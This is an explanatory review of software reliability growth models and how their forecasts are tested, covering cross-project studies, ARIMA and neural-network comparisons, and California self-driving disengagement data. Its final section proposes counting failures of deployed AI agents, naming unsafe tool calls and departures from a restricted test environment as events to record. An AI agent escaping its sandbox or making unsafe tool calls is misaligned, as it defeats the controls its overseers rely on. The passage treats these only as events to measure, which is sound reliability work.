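### Tests on many projects

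Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma's 1992 comparison covered large and small projects from several sources. The Musa-Okumoto curve gave good forecasts for most of them. The delayed S-shaped curve, in which the failure rate rises before it falls, generally gave poor forecasts, even though it fitted some of the records well.

Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) ran a larger test with a neural network in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*. They used the first half of each of 60 failure logs to forecast the running total of failures, and scored the forecasts at every point in the second half. Half a log is too little data to train a network, so for each project they generated 59 artificial logs from four standard growth curves with random parameters. They trained the network on the artificial logs that most resembled the project's own log, to predict the next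 total from the previous eight. They then forecast the second half by feeding the network's predictions back in as inputs.

The network's median MAE was 12.2 failures, compared with 14.4 for a growth curve chosen separately for each project. The network did better than the curve by at least 5 percent on 38 projects and worse by at least 5 percent on 21. A network trained on real logs from the other projects had a median MAE of 18.0.

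It's doubtful that this shows a general advantage over growth curves. Kim and colleagues chose each project's curve by its fit to the first half, a method that did badly in Keiller and Miller's experiment. All six candidate curves eventually level off, so they didn't include the Musa-Okumoto curve, which did best in that experiment. Doubling the number of artificial logs from 59 to 118 also raised the network's median MAE to 16.7, which is worse than the growth curves, and it stayed worse with three, four and five times the original number. Kim and colleagues used 59 to match the number of real logs available to the rival network, but they set the noise level and the length of the artificial logs by comparing forecast errors on the same 60 projects.

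Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) used far more data in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, covering 383,788 defects from 88 open-source projects. They fitted nine growth curves to each project's full history and held out no data, so the study measures fit rather than forecast accuracy. Its main measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. Average R² ranged from 0.90 for the worst curve to 0.98 for the best.

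Those R² values are weak evidence for a model, because almost any rising curve has a high R² on a running total. Take the Goel-Okumoto curve from the earlier examples, with a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour. Its failure rate falls by 63 percent over the first 100 hours, yet a straight line, which assumes a constant rate, fits the curve over that period with an R² of 0.98. For the next 20 hours, the line forecasts 12.4 failures, while the true curve gives 6.7.

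Mičko and colleagues warn that a curve that fits well can still predict badly. They cite an earlier study of five open-source projects in which the Weibull curve had the best fit but the worst forecasts.

### Flexible models on a single log

Other researchers have replaced growth curves with general methods for time series. Silva, Paudel and colleagues, in *An ARIMA-Based Windowing Model for Software Reliability*, used ARIMA, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. Their windowed version cuts the fitting data into four equal pieces, fits a separate model to each, and forecasts from the last one. They tested both versions on one log of 181 intervals, with these root mean squared errors on the held-out part:

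| Share of the log fitted | Plain ARIMA | Windowed ARIMA | Parameters, plain | Parameters, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 | 100.4 | 5 | 16 |
| 60% | 134.5 | 163.0 | 23 | 45 |
| 70% | 47.0 | 9.8 | 5 | 27 |
| 80% | 20.4 | 2.6 | 10 | 38 |

Silva and colleagues emphasize the last two rows, where the windowed model's error is about 5 and 8 times lower. At the two earlier splits its error is higher, by a factor of three at the first, although it has the better fit at all four splits.

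They attribute the reversal to the amount of data, because with a short record the many parameters fit small variations that don't continue. That is plausible, but four overlapping windows from one log can't establish it. The plain model is also an erratic benchmark. Its error quadrupled when the share of data rose from 50 to 60 percent, because the selection procedure chose 23 parameters instead of 5. The comparison includes neither a growth curve nor a forecast of no further failures, which might be hard to beat near the end of a log.

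Pritchard, Flavin and colleagues did compare their models with growth curves in *Application of Recurrent Neural Network to Software Reliability and Defect Prediction*, again on one log. Fitted to 80 percent of the data, the Goel-Okumoto curve had a mean squared error of 28.0 on the rest, and the best neural network had 2.2. With 90 percent fitted, the errors were 41.2 and 1.5. But Pritchard and colleagues don't specify what input the networks received during the held-out period. If it included the latest observed count, the networks were forecasting only one step ahead, while the curve was forecasting the whole window from the end of the fitted data.

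### Disengagements on California roads

The best-known public failure records for an AI system are the disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Merkel (2018) made an early attempt to forecast disengagements in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*. The paper used data from Waymo and Cruise, which had driven far more test miles in the state than any other company. Merkel fitted growth curves to the first two-thirds of the monthly data and extended them over the rest.

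The fitting program found no plausible parameters for the Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa-Okumoto curve predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. Merkel reports typical errors of 2.87 and 2.77 disengagements on the running total, only slightly above the 2.50 and 2.47 for curves fitted to the complete records. The paper doesn't make clear whether the first pair of errors covers only the held-out months. If it also covers the fitted months, the close fit there would hide some of the forecast error. Merkel gives no predicted count for the held-out window, so the evidence for the claim in the title consists mainly of two plots.

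In 2019, Zhao, Robu and colleagues tested forecasts of the distance to Waymo's next disengagement, but not of the number of disengagements in a later window. Two later studies of the California reports tested no forecasts. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021 version; published in a journal in 2022) fitted all 24 months from December 2017 to November 2019 and held out no window. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same records and also used every month. They contribute a measure of how much more the counts vary than a Poisson model allows.

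They model each company's monthly count as Poisson, with a mean equal to the miles driven that month times a rate that changes by a fixed percentage each month. For each month, they divide the squared difference between the observed and fitted counts by the fitted count. The dispersion, φ, is the sum of these values divided by the number of months minus the number of parameters. It should be close to 1 if the counts are Poisson. The 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from their published slopes and standard errors.

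| Company | Disengagements | φ | Monthly change in rate per mile | 95% interval, allowing for φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

With 24 months of Poisson data, φ would fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95 percent of cases. The values for Cruise and Zoox are well inside that range, but those for Waymo and Pony AI are outside it. To allow for the extra variation, Pan, Hong and Xie multiply each standard error by √φ. For Waymo, this raises the standard error of the slope from 0.011 to 0.016, against an estimated slope of −0.021, so a borderline decline becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pan, Hong and Xie conclude that Waymo's record justified further monitoring but not a claim of progress. Hong,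 Min and colleagues had reported a decreasing trend in the same record, with the rate falling from about 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles.

The correction widens the intervals without explaining the extra variation, as Pan, Hong and Xie point out. Differences between cars are an unlikely cause, because Hong, Min and colleagues tested for them and found almost none in any fleet. The flexible spline curve in the earlier study scored better on AIC than the best growth curve by 13 points for Waymo and 19 points for Pony AI, the two companies with high dispersion. It made almost no difference for Cruise and Zoox. This suggests that the extra variation for Waymo and Pony AI came from an underlying rate that rose and fell in ways no smooth trend follows, which would make forecasts that extend such a trend less reliable.

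A forecast from these estimates would be imprecise even if the trend continued. If Waymo's rate midway through the record was its two-year average of 83 disengagements per million miles, extending the estimated slope gives about 57 per million miles for the following year. The slope's interval alone gives a range of 32 to 100.

### Forecasting the miles

Merkel and the two studies that tested no forecasts all use the miles the cars actually drove, so Merkel's forecasts are ex post. Mileage would have been hard to predict for Merkel's two companies, because Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona toward the end of the record and drove less in California, while Cruise drove more.

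If the expected count is m and the mileage typically differs from the plan by a fraction c, the variance of the count around the forecast is roughly

φm + (cm)²

Waymo averaged 112 disengagements a year. With φ = 2.03, chance variation gives a standard deviation of about 15 if months vary independently. A 30 percent uncertainty in mileage contributes a standard deviation of 34. At these values, mileage contributes more error than chance when the expected count is above 23. A large fleet's forecast can therefore fail mainly because the fleet drove more or less than expected.

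One way around this is to define the held-out window in miles, for example the next 500,000 miles instead of the next six months. The forecaster then knows the exposure in advance, and only the window's end date is uncertain. This works directly for Merkel's curve, in which the disengagement rate depends on the total miles driven so far. In the other two analyses the rate depends on the date, so the forecaster still has to know when the cars will drive those miles.

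The two approaches also make different assumptions about why the cars improve. If a fleet stayed parked for six months while engineers worked on the software in simulation, Merkel's curve would forecast no improvement, while a curve based on dates would forecast six months of improvement. Neither assumption is obviously right. Merkel notes that many of Waymo's improvements reportedly came from simulation, but that the simulated situations often started from disengagements on the road.

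### New releases and new rules

A forecast assumes that the process in the fitting window continues through the held-out window. A software release can change that process within a day. In Tandem's combined record for Releases 2 and 3, the running total was flattening until about 9,700 hours of testing, when new functionality entered the test and the total began to climb faster again. No curve fitted to the earlier hours could have forecast this without information about the release schedule.

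The break is harder to see for self-driving cars. Waymo also tested on a private track, in simulation and in Arizona, where companies didn't have to disclose disengagements. Fixes from that testing presumably reached the California cars without adding any California miles. Merkel expects companies to start in easy conditions and move on to bad weather and heavy traffic, in which case the disengagement rate could rise even while the software improves.

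The fleet may also change. During Pony AI's first 200 days in the 2017–2019 record, all the disengagements came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day. Hong, Min and colleagues estimate that the company's disengagement rate fell from about 10 per thousand miles to about 0.1. Much of that improvement therefore comes from comparing two little-used cars with a later, larger fleet.

A change in reporting rules can make earlier and later failure counts hard to compare, even if nothing about the cars changes. According to Hong, Min and colleagues, companies reported only monthly totals before December 2017 and exact dates afterward, so they started their analysis at the change. Merkel says the earlier reports already gave a date and time for each event, so the level of detail may have varied between companies. A switch from monthly totals to exact dates is fairly harmless for count forecasts,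 because an analyst can add up the dated events by month.

A change in what counts as a disengagement would be much worse. Merkel warns that if regulators made approval depend on the disengagement rate, companies might tell their drivers not to take over in marginal situations. The count would then fall with no gain in safety. Cars without a safety driver create a more basic problem. Nobody is there to take over, so a curve fitted to years of driving with safety drivers has no matching count to forecast. California had started a program for such cars by the time of the 2021 study.

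Pan, Hong and Xie recommend recording the software version with every event and treating each update as a repair, so that analysts can compare failure counts before and after each one. In a forecast test, analysts could then score windows with and without a major update separately.

### The dispute over growth models

The National Research Council concluded in 2015 that growth models have at best limited use for predicting software reliability, and imperfect repairs were only one of its reasons. The same program can fail at quite different rates for different users, and the environment and hardware also matter, so a curve based only on time omits much of what determines the count. Developers also often work until their software passes every automated test, which leaves few failures for fitting a model. By the time failures in actual use show the true rate, fixing their causes may be too expensive.

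The Council preferred models based on measurements of the code, such as its complexity and the number of recently changed lines. These models can identify fault-prone parts of a program early. They don't by themselves predict the number of failures in the next month of testing, which a test manager needs for a schedule.

That need is the main argument for growth models. Wood wanted a forecast to help decide when to ship and how many support staff to assign. Merkel makes a similar case for self-driving cars. A fixed design would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it has a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and no company would leave its software unchanged for that long. A growth curve can use data from successive versions to estimate how much more testing it would take to reach a target. In 2019, Zhao, Robu and colleagues accepted growth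 models for planning but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

Tandem's Release 1 shows the value and the danger of such planning. Suppose a manager wanted to ship with 10 defects remaining. In week 10, after 5,823 hours, testers had found 75 defects and the curve predicted a total of 98. If the curve passes through the latest count, the plan would be to stop testing at about 9,200 hours. By then testers had found about 100 defects, and another 34 turned up in the first year of use. The manager would have shipped more than three times as many defects as intended.

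But a manager who refitted the curve every week would have seen the problem coming. In week 13 the refitted curve predicted a total of 123, and the same calculation put the stopping point at about 14,300 hours. The planned testing time had grown by more than half in three weeks, which would disrupt the schedule but was a useful warning not to ship. Planning differs from a single forecast because new data can correct an early mistake before anyone acts on it.

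The held-out results support this limited use. Forecasts made late in a test were often good enough to guide staffing, but early ones could be wrong by a factor of two. Wood advises waiting until a test is about 60 percent complete and the predicted total changes by no more than 10 percent a week. Even then, the width of the 90 percent interval was often more than twice the number of remaining defects. The Council's objection is strongest where a manager has only one chance to decide, or where the users will differ greatly from the testers.

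### Failure counts for deployed AI systems

The same methods could apply to AI agents, which use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest counting events such as unsafe tool calls, reuse of outdated memory or departures from a restricted test environment. Exposure could be measured in hours of work or number of tool calls. Each event's record would include the model and tool versions and the permissions in force.

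They argue that the main obstacle is a lack of data, not of statistical methods. Public registries describe AI incidents but don't record how much the systems were used. A rise in listed incidents may therefore reflect heavier use or more press attention rather than less reliable systems. An analyst could still fit a curve to such a list and forecast next year's entries. A good score would show that the curve predicts reported incidents, which may help whoever runs the registry, but it would be little evidence of how often the systems fail.

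Controlled experiments on agents record exposure, but the researchers create the tasks and often the faults. Pan, Hong and Xie want field observations to confirm the results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. They call for a shared repository that would record each failure with its exposure, software versions and operating conditions. They note that companies usually keep such data private.
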